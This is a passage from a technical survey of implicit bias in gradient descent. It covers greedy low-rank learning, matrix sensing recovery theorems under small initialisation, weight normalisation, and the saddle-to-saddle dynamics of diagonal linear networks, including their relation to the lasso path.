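Depth also has a disadvantage, because an uneven start can matter however small the initialisation is. Li and colleagues give a four-layer example in which D at W = 0 is diagonal with entries 2, 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1. W also starts diagonal, with entries of about α except for 16α in the second position. By the formula for the take-off time with four layers, the first mode takes off at about 0.25/√α and the second at 0.14/√α. The second mode therefore takes off first for any small α, although its eigenvalue is less than half as large. With two layers, the larger initial entry would only reduce the logarithm in the second mode's take-off time, and the first mode would take off first for small α.

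When Li and colleagues added random noise with a relative size of only 10⁻⁵ to the starting matrix, this exception disappeared and W turned towards the top eigenvector. They also proved that a rank-one starting matrix that overlaps with the top eigenvector turns towards it at any depth, because it follows power iteration at a changing speed. They conjecture that exceptions have probability zero for random starts.

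### When greedy steps miss the lowest rank

If some rank-one matrix fits the data, Li and colleagues expect the algorithm to find one in general, because gradient methods rarely get stuck at saddles. For higher ranks, they do not claim that it finds the lowest possible rank. Each stopping point is only a local minimum among matrices of its rank or less. If a rank-two matrix fits the data but the second phase settles at a worse local minimum, the algorithm goes on to rank three and may finish there or at a higher rank. Finding the lowest rank is NP-hard in general, so a local search is unlikely to succeed on every problem.

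Greedy Low-Rank Learning can miss the lowest-rank solution even on a two-by-two matrix. Suppose the diagonal entries are 2 and 1, and the other two are missing. Filling in both missing entries with √2 gives a rank-one fit. At W = 0, D is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, so the algorithm's first column points along (1, 0). The column's second coordinate stays exactly zero, and the first phase stops at (√2, 0). The second phase adds the column (0, 1), so the algorithm ends at the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, which has rank two.

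The first stopping point here is a saddle even among rank-one matrices, because a small change in the second coordinate would lower the loss. One of the conditions for the equivalence therefore fails, and gradient flow follows a different path from the algorithm. The two observed entries form a disconnected pattern of the kind Bai and colleagues studied, so the two rows of U grow in independent random directions, and W almost always ends at rank two as well. If both diagonal entries are 1, the top eigenvalue is not unique, so the algorithm's first direction is not uniquely defined.

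## Matrix sensing: guarantees with finite data and a finite start

In matrix sensing, each measurement is a weighted sum of all the target's entries, rather than a single entry as in matrix completion. Suitable coefficients in these sums allow much stronger theorems than matrix completion does. The theorems cover all of training and allow gradient steps of finite size, and two of them give an explicit size for the starting weights.

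### Measurements that preserve size

The target W* is a symmetric d-by-d matrix of low rank r with no negative eigenvalues. As before, measurement i is the number yᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, W*⟩, the sum of the entries of W* weighted by the entries of a known matrix Aᵢ. In the standard example, the entries of Aᵢ are independent Gaussian random numbers. The model is again W = UUᵀ, and the loss is proportional to the mean squared error over the m measurements.

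A symmetric 200-by-200 matrix has 20,100 distinct entries. With 10,000 measurements, infinitely many matrices fit the data, because some nonzero matrices give zero in every measurement. The restricted isometry property rules out such invisible matrices among those of low rank. It holds for rank q with constant δ < 1 if every matrix Z of rank at most q satisfies

(1 − δ)‖Z‖² ≤ (1/m) Σᵢ ⟨Aᵢ, Z⟩² ≤ (1 + δ)‖Z‖²

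where ‖Z‖² is the sum of Z's squared entries. Gaussian measurements almost always have this property once m exceeds a constant times dq/δ².

If two matrices of rank r fit the same data, their difference has rank at most 2r, and every measurement of it is zero. Under the restricted isometry property for rank 2r, this difference must be zero, so the target is the only fit of rank r. When δ is small enough, the target is also the fit with the least nuclear norm, as in matrix completion with enough observed entries.

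The property also controls the gradient. For this loss, the negative gradient D at a matrix W is

D = (1/m) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ⟨Aᵢ, W⟩) Aᵢ

If the data included the whole target, D would be W* − W. With restricted isometry, D is still close to W* − W as long as that difference has low rank, so training on the measurements nearly follows training on the whole target. This requires W to stay close to low rank throughout training, so a proof has to show that the part of W outside its low-rank approximation remains small.

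Matrix completion does not satisfy the restricted isometry property. A matrix with a single 1 in an unobserved position and zeros elsewhere has rank one, yet every measurement of it is zero. The matrix sensing recovery theorems that assume this property therefore do not apply to completion problems such as predicting film ratings.

### Recovery without a limit on the rank

Li, Ma and Zhang (2017), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*, proved that gradient descent recovers the target even when U is square and has far more weights than there are measurements. They scaled the target so that its largest eigenvalue is 1, and started U at α times an orthonormal matrix. The squared error in W is at most of order α√d/κ² from about time κ ln(d/α) until about time 1/√(dκα), where κ is the target's largest eigenvalue divided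 by its smallest nonzero one. For d = 100, κ = 1 and α = 10⁻¹⁰, this period lasts from time 28 to time 10,000, ignoring constants, so training need not stop at a carefully chosen moment.

The rank-one case shows how the proof works. Suppose the target is uuᵀ. Let R be the size of the part of U along u, and E the size of the rest. R grows at a rate close to 1 while it is small. If the data included the whole target, nothing would push E up. With measurements, E grows at a rate of at most

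2δE + 2δR

For δ = 0.01, the first term makes E grow by only about 2 per cent per unit of time. The second term comes from the part already learned. Once R is close to 1, this term can raise E to a size comparable to δ, however small α is.

For the general theorem, Li, Ma and Zhang removed the leak by updating the subspace at every gradient step. They start with the span of the target's eigenvectors and apply to it the same linear map that each step applies to U. The part of U inside the subspace therefore stays inside. The part outside grows at most fourfold in the time it takes to learn the target, so its final size depends on α.

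They extended the technique to a network whose hidden units square their inputs, where each example x acts as the measurement matrix xxᵀ. These matrices lack the restricted isometry property, so the result requires a modified form of gradient descent.

In the detailed version of the recovery theorem, the allowed δ shrinks as ln(1/α) grows, so a smaller initialisation requires more measurements. With a fixed set of data, the theorem therefore does not cover vanishing initialisation.

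### Alignment before growth

*Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning* (Stöger and Soltanolkotabi, 2021) removes this restriction and allows U to have any number of columns from r upwards. It divides training into three phases.

The first phase resembles a spectral method, a standard way to find a good starting point. The method computes D at W = 0, which needs only the data, and takes its r leading eigenvectors. By restricted isometry, this matrix is close to W*, so it has r large eigenvalues and the others are near zero. While the weights are tiny, t steps of gradient descent with step size μ multiply U by approximately (I + μD)ᵗ. This amounts to power iteration, which aligns U with the same eigenvectors.

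In the saddle-avoidance phase, the part of U aligned with the target grows exponentially, while the rest grows much more slowly. Refinement begins once even the weakest of the r directions has reached about a third of its final size. The error then shrinks by a constant factor per step, down to a floor bounded by a multiple of α^(21/16). Making α ten times smaller lowers this bound about twentyfold, while training time increases only logarithmically as α shrinks.

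Their experiments used 10,000 Gaussian measurements of a 200-by-200 matrix of rank 5. In one comparison, U had 180 columns. The training error and the error in W fell together at first when training started from α = 0.001. Starting from α = 0.5 led to lazy training, in which the training error fell to the limit of machine precision but the error in W barely changed.

The theorem requires a very small α when the eigenvalues are unequal. For a square random U, the upper bound on α contains the factor (2κ)^(−6κ), which is 1/64 for κ = 1 but about 2 × 10⁻²² for κ = 4. The strongest mode grows κ times as fast as the weakest, and it must still be small when the weakest has aligned. But for a square orthonormal start, α can be as large as about 1/(κ^1.5 d).

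### The best fit of each rank in turn

Jin, Li and colleagues (2023) proved in *Understanding Incremental Learning of Gradient Descent* that training from a small start also passes through the intermediate ranks in order. They define the best rank-s solution as the matrix with the lowest measurement loss among those with rank at most s and no negative eigenvalues. It is close to the sum of the target's s strongest modes, but usually not equal to it, because the measurements slightly distort distances. As α goes to zero, gradient descent comes arbitrarily close to the best solution of rank one, then rank two, and so on up to the target. If U has fewer columns than the target's rank, training ends at the best solution of the highest rank U allows.

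Li, Luo and Lyu proved that training follows Greedy Low-Rank Learning only under an unproved assumption about how training approaches each later saddle. Jin and colleagues avoided this assumption by starting their analysis from the beginning of training for each s. A random start contains a little of every mode, so they could follow the first s modes from there without analysing how training leaves the previous saddle.

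To do this, they split U into two parts at every step. The parallel part, of rank s, contains the combinations of columns that overlap with the s strongest modes. The orthogonal part contains the remaining combinations, which do not overlap with those modes. If the eigenvalues of modes s and s + 1 are a and b, the weakest direction of the parallel part grows at a rate of at least 0.5a + 0.5b until it reaches a fixed size. The orthogonal part grows at a rate of at most 0.4a + 0.6b. For eigenvalues 3 and 1, these bounds are 2 and 1.8. The true rates are further apart than the bounds because the proof allows for errors caused by the measurements.

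Even a small difference in growth rates makes the parallel part much larger than the orthogonal part if they grow for long enough. When the parallel part reaches ordinary size, the orthogonal part is at most of order α^(1/(4g)), where g is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues, counting zero as the last eigenvalue. This bound shrinks slowly to zero as α does. For eigenvalues 3 and 1, g is 3, so α = 10⁻¹² gives a bound of about 0.1, ignoring constants.

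The last step of the proof compares the real run with a hypothetical one. At this point, Jin and colleagues delete the orthogonal part, which leaves a matrix of rank s, and continue gradient descent from there. The rank cannot increase in this hypothetical run, and near the best rank-s solution gradient steps reliably move toward it, so the run converges to that solution. The real run differs from the hypothetical one only by the tiny orthogonal part. As α shrinks, the two runs stay close for longer, which gives the real one time to come near the same solution before the next mode grows.

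The three theorems have these conditions, leaving out logarithms and unspecified constants:

| | Li, Ma and Zhang | Stöger and Soltanolkotabi | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns of U | d | r or more | Any number |
| Largest δ | κ⁻³r^(−1/2) | κ⁻²r^(−1/2) | 10⁻¹²g^(−4.5)r⁻¹ |
| Gaussian measurements | dr²κ⁶ | dr²κ⁴ | 10²⁴dr³g⁹ |
| Largest α | 1/d, or 1/κ² if smaller | Exponentially small in κ for a random start | Small enough, no value given |

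Nuclear norm minimisation needs a number of measurements that grows only linearly with the rank r. When Stöger and Soltanolkotabi wrote their paper, every proof for factorised models required at least quadratic growth in r, although experiments suggested that linear growth was enough for these models too.

The number 10²⁴ is far larger than any practical data set or the number of entries in any matrix of realistic size. The third theorem therefore establishes the order of learning in principle, but does not show that it occurs with few measurements. The evidence that it does is experimental. Jin and colleagues trained on 1,000 measurements of a 50-by-50 matrix of rank 5, which has 1,275 distinct entries. Starting from α = 0.001, W spent long periods near the sum of the strongest one, two, three and four modes before it reached the target, which it did not do from α = 1.

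### What extra columns cost

The true rank is usually unknown, so it is safer to give U too many columns than too few. In Stöger and Soltanolkotabi's experiments with a rank-5 target, increasing the number of columns from 5 to 10 reduced the number of steps needed to reach a small error, but increasing it from 10 to 30 made little further difference.

But extra columns slow down the end of training. They create modes whose target strength is zero, and for s = 0 the equation for one mode becomes

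du/dt = −2u²,  so that  u(t) = u₀/(1 + 2u₀t)

An unwanted mode therefore shrinks only like 1/(2t). Starting from 0.000001, it takes 500,000 units of time to halve. The factor u, which delays the growth of a useful mode, also delays the removal of an unwanted one. According to *On the Benefits of Weight Normalization for Overparameterized Matrix Sensing* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Xiong, Ding and Du proved in 2024 that when U has more than r columns, gradient descent on UUᵀ cannot reduce the error faster than 1/t, even with unlimited data. The error falls exponentially when U has exactly r columns.

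The loss also has no curvature at the solution in the directions of the extra columns. *On the Computational and Statistical Complexity of Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing* points out that earlier bounds on the error from noisy data then either fail or become infinite. A small initialisation limits this problem by keeping the unwanted modes small, but the useful modes then take longer to appear.

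When the target is not symmetric, the model has two factors, L and R, with product LRᵀ. Multiplying L by 1,000 and dividing R by 1,000 leaves the product unchanged, but makes the loss so steep in the direction of R that gradient descent needs much smaller steps. A common remedy is to add a penalty on the difference between LᵀL and RᵀR, which keeps the factors balanced. Small starting weights keep them nearly balanced without the penalty. Alexander and colleagues restate a theorem by Soltanolkotabi and others that guarantees recovery with two factors and no penalty.

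Balance does not speed up the removal of unwanted modes, however. In the aligned equation of Dominé and colleagues, a mode with target strength zero and imbalance λ follows

du/dt = −u√(λ² + 4u²)

It decays like 1/t when λ = 0, but for any other λ it eventually decays exponentially at rate |λ|. A penalty that removes all imbalance would therefore remove the faster exponential decay.

Another option for two factors is preconditioning, which rescales each factor's gradient using the inverse of the other factor's Gram matrix, so that short columns can change as quickly, relative to their length, as long ones. *Efficient Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing from Noisy Measurements via Alternating Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2025) updates the factors alternately in this way. The error shrinks by a constant factor per step while the gradient is large compared with the noise, and it is already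 close to the best possible by the time the gradient is small.

### Separating direction from magnitude

Wei and colleagues changed the form of the model instead. Their version of weight normalisation writes W = XΘXᵀ, where the columns of X are perpendicular unit vectors and Θ is a small symmetric matrix. This separates directions (X) from magnitudes (Θ). When the directions are fixed, fitting Θ is linear regression, so an unwanted magnitude decays exponentially and the start does not have to be small.

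The steps remain, because training still has to find the directions. For a 300-by-300 target of rank 5 and an X with ten columns, the error plateaued near the best approximation of rank one, then of rank two, and so on. More columns shortened the plateaus. With a square X, whose columns span the whole space from the start, training converged very quickly.

The theorem for this model guarantees exponential convergence after a first phase of limited length, and greater width shortens that phase and speeds up convergence. But it requires restricted isometry for matrices of rank greater than the number of columns in X. The number of Gaussian measurements in the bound is at least of order d⁴, while the matrix has only about d²/2 distinct entries. The comparison of different widths also used 50,000 measurements of a matrix with 45,150 distinct entries, so it is weak evidence about recovery from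 incomplete data. A test on a 32-by-32 image of a horse gives better evidence, because it used 50,000 measurements of a rank-one matrix with about 525,000 distinct entries. In that test, 100 steps with weight normalisation recovered the image more accurately than 200 steps of ordinary gradient descent.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Direction–Magnitude Decomposition for Low-Rank Matrix Optimization*, trained X on a separate principal component analysis objective that does not involve Θ. This reduced the bound on the number of steps from order κ⁴ to order κ². They also turned the incremental learning into a recursive algorithm that uses a single column to find the strongest eigenvector and its eigenvalue, then repeats for the next, so nobody has to choose a width in advance. The recursive version needs well-separated eigenvalues. The theorems for both versions assume that the whole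 target is observed, and the evidence for matrix sensing and completion comes from experiments.

### Guessing the weights instead of training them

A proof that gradient descent recovers the target does not show that the recovery is due to gradient descent. Alexander and colleagues replaced gradient descent with random guessing and accepted any guess whose training loss fell below a threshold. They computed the error of these guesses only in directions that the measurements do not cover, and found that it increased with width and decreased with depth.

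In a two-layer factorisation, each entry of the product matrix is a sum with one term per hidden unit. As the number of units grows, the entries approach independent Gaussian variables. For such a matrix, the measured directions contain no information about the unmeasured ones, so discarding guesses that do not fit the data does not make the remaining guesses more accurate on the rest of the matrix. The theorem also covers factorisations of any fixed greater depth, and activation functions such as tanh. With Gaussian weights, the advantage that guesses fitting the data have over arbitrary ones shrinks to zero at least as fast as one over the square root of the width.

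In experiments with 15 measurements of a 5-by-5 rank-one matrix, guessing became no better than chance as the factorisation's width increased. Gradient descent from small weights stayed accurate at every width for linear and tanh factorisations, and was somewhat less accurate with leaky ReLU, an activation function that shrinks negative inputs.

Depth helps because a product of random matrices stretches some directions more than others, and the differences compound with each layer until one singular value dominates. A deep linear factorisation is therefore almost rank one before it is fitted to any data. If such a matrix also fits measurements that satisfy restricted isometry, it must be close to a rank-one target. Among random guesses that fit the measurements, the probability of being far from the target falls at least as fast as one over the depth. In experiments with up to ten layers,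 guessing approached the accuracy of gradient descent.

The depth theorem covers only rank-one targets. An almost rank-one matrix cannot fit a target with two strong modes, so the theorem does not show that depth alone finds the lowest rank in general. The width theorem keeps the loss threshold fixed as the width grows, so it does not rule out better results with a much stricter threshold at each width. Guessing is so slow that it can be tested only on tiny problems.

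These results suggest that recovery in wide two-layer factorisations comes from training. The start must also be small, since Stöger and Soltanolkotabi's run from α = 0.5 fitted the data but missed the target. In deeper factorisations, a low-rank result is weaker evidence about the role of training.

Recovery also does not require learning in steps. In Stöger and Soltanolkotabi's experiments, the five nonzero eigenvalues were all equal, so the modes had no order of strength to appear in, but runs from a small start still recovered the target. The proofs of recovery need the unwanted part of W to stay small while the useful modes grow, whether together or one at a time.

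## Diagonal linear networks: the whole path computed

A diagonal linear network is a linear regression in which each coefficient is a product of two weights. Its components are single coordinates, which cannot rotate during training the way a matrix's singular directions do. Researchers can therefore calculate every plateau and jump in advance for almost any regression data, without assuming whitened inputs or restricted isometry.

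### From products to a mirror flow

The network takes an input with d features and returns β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, where βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, each pair of weights follows the two-weight equations independently. If the features are correlated, the pairs interact, because the error in one coefficient changes the slopes for the others.

Write gᵢ for the slope of the loss with respect to βᵢ. Gradient flow on the weights gives

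duᵢ/dt = −gᵢvᵢ,  dvᵢ/dt = −gᵢuᵢ

Adding and subtracting these equations separates them:

d(uᵢ + vᵢ)/dt = −gᵢ(uᵢ + vᵢ),  d(uᵢ − vᵢ)/dt = gᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ)

Let Gᵢ be the accumulated value of −gᵢ since the start of training. The sum of the weights grows by the factor e^(Gᵢ), and the difference shrinks by the same factor. Suppose each uᵢ starts at √2·α and each vᵢ at zero, so that βᵢ starts at zero and can grow in either direction. Since 4uv = (u + v)² − (u − v)²,

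βᵢ = α² sinh(2Gᵢ),  or  Gᵢ = ½ arcsinh(βᵢ/α²)

In plain regression from zero, βᵢ equals Gᵢ. Here a transformed version of βᵢ does:

d/dt [½ arcsinh(βᵢ/α²)] = −gᵢ

This is a mirror flow, which means gradient flow in transformed coordinates. The transformation is the slope of a convex function called the potential. Integrating ½ arcsinh(β/α²) gives

φ(β) = ½ Σᵢ [βᵢ arcsinh(βᵢ/α²) − √(βᵢ² + α⁴) + α²]

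This potential is called the hyperbolic entropy. Arcsinh is roughly linear near zero and roughly logarithmic far from it. A coefficient much smaller than α² therefore changes at a steady rate, as in plain regression, while a larger one grows in proportion to its size.

### Where training ends

When there are fewer examples than features, many coefficient vectors fit the data perfectly. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, 2020) proved that if training reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the one with the smallest potential.

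The mirror flow makes the proof short. Every gradient is a linear combination of the training inputs, so the vector G is one too. If β is the final fit and β′ is any other perfect fit, their difference is perpendicular to all the training inputs and hence to G. G is also the slope of the potential at β, so moving from β towards β′ doesn't change the potential to first order. Because the potential is convex, its value at β′ cannot be smaller than at β.

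When α is large, the potential is close to Σβᵢ²/(4α²), so training finds the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm, as plain linear regression trained from zero does. When α is small, the potential is close to ln(1/α)·Σ|βᵢ|, so training approaches the fit with the smallest ℓ₁ norm (the sum of absolute values), the vector counterpart of the nuclear norm. Minimising the ℓ₁ norm tends to set many coefficients to zero.

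For example, take the single measurement from the commuting case again, now as a data point that requires 2β₁ + β₂ = 2. The fit with the smallest Euclidean norm is (0.8, 0.4), and the one with the smallest ℓ₁ norm is (1, 0). Solving for the end of training gives:

| α | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.811 | 0.379 |
| 0.1 | 0.965 | 0.069 |
| 0.01 | 0.996 | 0.007 |

The difference matters when the true coefficients are sparse. If r of the d coefficients are nonzero and the inputs are Gaussian, the number of examples needed is proportional to r ln d for the least-ℓ₁ fit and to d for the least-Euclidean fit. In simulations by Woodworth and colleagues, the largest α that still gave accurate predictions was extremely small when the number of examples was close to the minimum for the least-ℓ₁ fit, but much larger with slightly more examples. They recommend using this largest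 α, because training with a smaller one stays longer near the saddle at zero.

The relative sizes of the starting weights also affect the result when α is large. Multiplying one coordinate's starting weights by 10 divides its quadratic penalty by 100. In the limit of small α, all coordinates have the same penalty regardless of their relative starting weights.

Woodworth and colleagues tested whether gradient flow finds the perfect fit nearest to the starting weights. They found that this explanation gives the right answer at both extremes of α but the wrong potential in between. The distance-based penalty also approaches the ℓ₁ norm much faster than the true potential does as α shrinks.

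### How small the start must be

The approximation ln(1/α)·Σ|βᵢ| improves only logarithmically as α shrinks, so the early theory gave pessimistic estimates of how small α must be. For the potential to be proportional to the ℓ₁ norm within a relative error of ε for all vectors at once, α must be smaller than d raised to a negative power of order 1/ε.

A particular data set can be much easier. In *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, Matt and Stöger (2025) calculate how quickly the fit at the end of training approaches the least-ℓ₁ fit, assuming the least-ℓ₁ fit is unique. They write each coefficient as uᴺ − vᴺ and start both uᴺ and vᴺ at a. For two layers, this is the model above with a = α²/2.

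A single data point shows where their result comes from. Suppose fitting it requires β₁ + cβ₂ = 1, with c between 0 and 1, so the least-ℓ₁ fit is (1, 0). With two layers, β₁ grows by a factor of about 1/a and β₂ by about (1/a)^c, so β₂ ends near a^(1−c). In the table above, c is ½, so a tenfold reduction in α, and hence a hundredfold reduction in a, eventually makes β₂ ten times smaller.

For general data, a constant ρ takes the place of c. Any change to the least-ℓ₁ fit that keeps the fit perfect makes some zero coefficients nonzero and, to first order, reduces the total absolute value of the already nonzero coefficients by some amount. The constant ρ is the largest possible ratio of this reduction to the total absolute value of the newly nonzero coefficients. It is below 1 because no other perfect fit has an equally small ℓ₁ norm. Matt and Stöger proved upper and lower bounds showing that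 the error shrinks like a^(1−ρ) with two layers and like a with three or more.

If ρ = 0.9, a two-layer network needs an initialisation 10 billion times smaller to reduce the error tenfold. In the single-point example with c = 0.9, β₂ ends at about 1,000a in a three-layer network and about 100a in a four-layer network. In deep linear networks of the same depths, a mode of strength 0.9 grows by the same factors while a mode of strength 1 is being learned.

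Matt and Stöger tested the bounds on 60 random measurements of a vector with 300 coordinates, five of them nonzero. Without noise, the errors shrank at the predicted rates. Noise gave the least-ℓ₁ fit many more nonzero coefficients and pushed ρ close to 1, so the two-layer error fell very slowly. With 3 per cent noise and initialisations of practical size, models with three or more layers estimated the true vector about as accurately as the least-ℓ₁ fit, but the two-layer model did not, even at a = 10⁻⁷. These experiments computed the end points by mirror descent on the coefficients instead of training the layers, which should make no difference when the steps are small.

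Width also affects whether an initialisation counts as small. Woodworth and colleagues considered a matrix UVᵀ whose factors have k columns of random weights of size α. Positive and negative terms largely cancel in each entry of UVᵀ, so the entries have size α²√k, but the squared length of each row of U is about α²k. With a million columns and α = 0.01, the entries of the product are about 0.1, while the squared lengths are about 100. For commuting measurements and very large k, they proved that the lengths determine the training regime, so a wide factorisation can be lazy even when its product starts near zero.

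### A gauge for each coordinate

The potential determines the solution that training reaches. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, Pesme and Flammarion used the same mirror flow to derive the whole path to that solution as α goes to zero.

As in the other two-layer models, training from a tiny start takes a time of order ln(1/α). Pesme and Flammarion therefore measure time in units of ln(1/α) and divide the accumulated gradients by the same number, which gives sᵢ = Gᵢ/ln(1/α). The formula for βᵢ then becomes, for nonzero sᵢ and small α,

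|βᵢ| ≈ ½α^(2 − 2|sᵢ|)

So sᵢ measures the coefficient βᵢ even when βᵢ is far too small to see. At sᵢ = 0.5, βᵢ is about α/2. It reaches ordinary size only when sᵢ reaches 1 or −1, and it would grow without bound if sᵢ went beyond. In the limit, each sᵢ therefore stays between −1 and 1. If −1 < sᵢ < 1, βᵢ is zero. If sᵢ = 1, βᵢ can be zero or positive, and if sᵢ = −1, it can be zero or negative.

These conditions determine the whole path:

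1. Start with every βᵢ and every sᵢ at zero.
2. Compute the slopes gᵢ at the current β. If they are all zero, stop.
3. Keep β fixed and move each sᵢ at the constant rate −gᵢ until one of them arrives at 1 or −1.
4. Find the β with the lowest loss among vectors that satisfy the sign conditions for the current s. Jump there and return to step 2.

Every stopping point before the last is a saddle, where β has the lowest loss achievable using only its nonzero coordinates. The loss falls at every jump, and the last point is the fit with the smallest ℓ₁ norm, or the ordinary least-squares solution if that is unique.

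Pesme and Flammarion proved that gradient flow converges to this path as α goes to zero, uniformly over any period that avoids the jump times. They assumed only that the features are in general position, which rules out exact coincidences and holds with probability 1 for data from a continuous distribution. The theorem gives no rate of convergence. In their experiments, the match with the limiting path worsened after each saddle.

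They later learned that Burger and colleagues had published the algorithm in 2013 as a method for compressed sensing, with no connection to neural networks.

### A coordinate that switches off and changes sign

A two-variable example from the same paper shows how complicated the path can be. The target is β* = (−0.2, 2) and the loss is ½(β − β*)ᵀM(β − β*). The matrix M = XᵀX contains the dot products between the features, and its rows are (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.1).

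At β = 0, the rates −gᵢ are the entries of Mβ*, 0.2 and 0.16. Both are positive, although the first coefficient should end up negative. The first feature overlaps so much with the second that, on its own, it predicts the output best with a positive coefficient.

| Rescaled time | β | Rates of s₁ and s₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | (0, 0) | 0.2, 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 5 to 6.67 | (0.2, 0) | 0, 0.12 | 0.12 |
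| 6.67 to 23.33 | (0, 1.6) | −0.12, 0 | 0.012 |
| After 23.33 | (−0.2, 2) | 0, 0 | 0 |

The gauge s₁ reaches 1 at time 5, when s₂ is at 0.8. The first coefficient then jumps to 0.2, its best value while the second is zero. After the jump, s₂ rises more slowly, at a rate of 0.12, and reaches 1 after another 1.67 units of time.

At time 6.67 both gauges are at 1, so both coefficients may be positive but neither may be negative. This excludes the perfect fit. The best allowed vector is (0, 1.6), so the first coefficient returns to zero as the second appears. The first coefficient's gauge must then fall from 1 to −1, which takes 2/0.12 = 16.67 units of time, before that coefficient can reappear with a negative sign.

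The delay occurs because u² − v² stays at 2α² throughout training. The product uv can change sign only when one of the weights passes through zero, and at that moment the other has size √2·α. The weights therefore have to return to their initial scale and escape from it a second time.

The number of nonzero coefficients in this example goes from 0 to 1, stays at 1 and then rises to 2. With other data, several coordinates can switch on and off at the same jump, and the number of nonzero coefficients can fall. The solution therefore need not become steadily more complex, although the loss decreases at every jump. The first jump also need not produce the largest drop in loss. In this example, it removes 14 per cent of the initial loss, and the second removes 77 per cent.

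The steps are distinct only when the initialisation is very small. At α = 0.001, one unit of rescaled time is 6.9 units of ordinary time, so the first two jumps are about 11.5 ordinary units apart. By the formula for a single mode, the first coefficient would take about 11 units to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of its final value of 0.2, so the two rises would overlap. At α = 10⁻¹⁰, the gap is 38 units, which is long enough for a plateau to form between them.

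The behaviour is simpler under restricted isometry, when the features are nearly perpendicular to one another. Pesme and Flammarion proved that if the true coefficients are also sparse and differ enough in size, the network learns them from largest to smallest, at times close to 1/|βᵢ|, and none returns to zero once learned.

### Why the steepest direction is not always next

Greedy Low-Rank Learning selects its next direction using only the errors at the current saddle. A similar rule for diagonal networks would activate the coordinate with the steepest slope, as the older method orthogonal matching pursuit does. Pesme and Flammarion point out that this rule gives the wrong path, and that matching pursuit doesn't always end at the least-ℓ₁ fit.

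The rule fails because the gauges keep their values from one saddle to the next. Suppose three gauges start at 0 and rise at rates 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the first coordinate activates at time 1, changing the other two rates to 0.1 and 0.2. The third coordinate now has the steeper slope, but its gauge is at 0.1 and would take 4.5 more units of time to reach the edge. The second gauge is at 0.9 and would take only 1, so the second coordinate activates next.

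The condition that Li and colleagues assumed for later saddles also fails here. When the first coordinate activates, the second coefficient is of order α^0.2 and the third, which now has the steepest slope, is of order α^1.8. The third coefficient's share of the displacement from the saddle therefore vanishes as α goes to zero, instead of staying above a fixed fraction as the condition requires. In a full matrix, the eigenvectors change from one saddle to the next, so the leftover small part usually overlaps with the new top eigenvector, but coordinates have no such overlap.

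### When coordinates only switch on

Berthier (2022), in *Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved an earlier theorem for data where no coordinate ever decreases. He used one weight u per coordinate, with coefficient u²/4, so no coefficient can be negative. He assumed that every feature correlates positively with the output and that no two features correlate positively with each other. These assumptions require at least as many examples as features, which excludes the problems where implicit bias matters most.

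Under these conditions every coefficient grows throughout training, and each one that activates speeds up the others. Suppose two features have length 1, their dot product is −0.5, and their dot products with the output are 1 and 0.2. If all coefficients start at ε and time is measured in units of ln(1/ε), the first coefficient activates at time 1. If the features were orthogonal, the second would activate at time 5. But once the first is active, it raises the second's growth rate from 0.2 to 0.7, so the second activates at time 2.14.

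Berthier also derived a formula for the total training time. If M contains the dot products between the features and r those between the features and the output, all coefficients are close to their final values after a time of

ln(1/ε) · maxᵢ (M⁻¹1)ᵢ/(M⁻¹r)ᵢ

where 1 is a vector of ones. In the example, this gives 2.14 ln(1/ε), the moment when the second coefficient appears. Such a precise time is unusual for a problem with a non-convex loss.

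Even here, the network does not have to learn coefficients in order of importance. In a simulation with four features, the last coefficient to appear ended up the second largest and caused the biggest drop in the loss.

### The average of the path and the lasso

The lasso, a standard method for sparse regression, minimises the loss plus a penalty of 1/μ times the ℓ₁ norm. As μ increases, the penalty weakens and the solution traces a continuous path from zero to the fit with the smallest ℓ₁ norm. A diagonal network has no penalty and moves between the same two end points in jumps, but its path is closely related to the lasso's.

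At a lasso solution, −μgᵢ equals 1 for every positive coefficient and −1 for every negative one, and lies between −1 and 1 for the rest. The gauges of a diagonal network obey the same rules, except that sᵢ accumulates the slopes over the whole of training. With a squared loss, each slope is a linear function of β plus a constant. The slope accumulated up to rescaled time τ is therefore τ times the slope at β̄, the average of β over that period:

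sᵢ(τ) = −τ gᵢ(β̄)

So β̄ meets the lasso conditions for μ = τ, as long as every coordinate that is nonzero in the average still has its gauge at the matching edge. This holds if no coordinate ever moves back toward zero. In that case, training time acts as an inverse penalty, and one training run traces the entire lasso path.

*Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (Berthier, 2025) proves the exact match when μ times the lasso solution rises or falls steadily in each coordinate. Of 1,000 random problems with three examples and four features, 76 per cent met this condition. For the others, the paper bounds how far the average can be from optimal. The bound grows while a coordinate retreats and tends to shrink afterwards. In the plotted examples, the average came within 4 per cent of the best lasso objective, and the gap was about ten times smaller when the condition held.

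The two-variable example violates the condition. At time 10, the network is at (0, 1.6) and its average is (0.033, 0.533). The first coordinate has already returned to zero, but its earlier values still contribute to the average. The lasso solution for μ = 10 is (0, 0.6). Its objective is 0.122, compared with 0.123 for the average, so the match is close even though the condition fails. The lasso also removes the first coefficient at μ = 8.33 and brings it back with a negative sign at μ = 25.

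Stopping a network early differs from using the lasso. Both give sparse solutions, but the lasso also shrinks the coefficients it keeps. In this example, when the first coefficient is zero, the best-fitting value for the second is 1.6. The lasso at μ = 10 sets it to 0.6, while the network sets it to 1.6. According to Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien, this is why statisticians value the flow behind the 2013 algorithm as an alternative to the lasso.

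### More layers, and starting weights that still matter

A deeper diagonal network multiplies three or more weights for each coordinate. Woodworth and colleagues showed that the least-ℓ₁ fit remains the limit at every depth if each coefficient is a difference of two powers that start equal. This starting point treats all coordinates alike and favours neither sign. In *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (July 2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues worked out what happens from more general starting weights.

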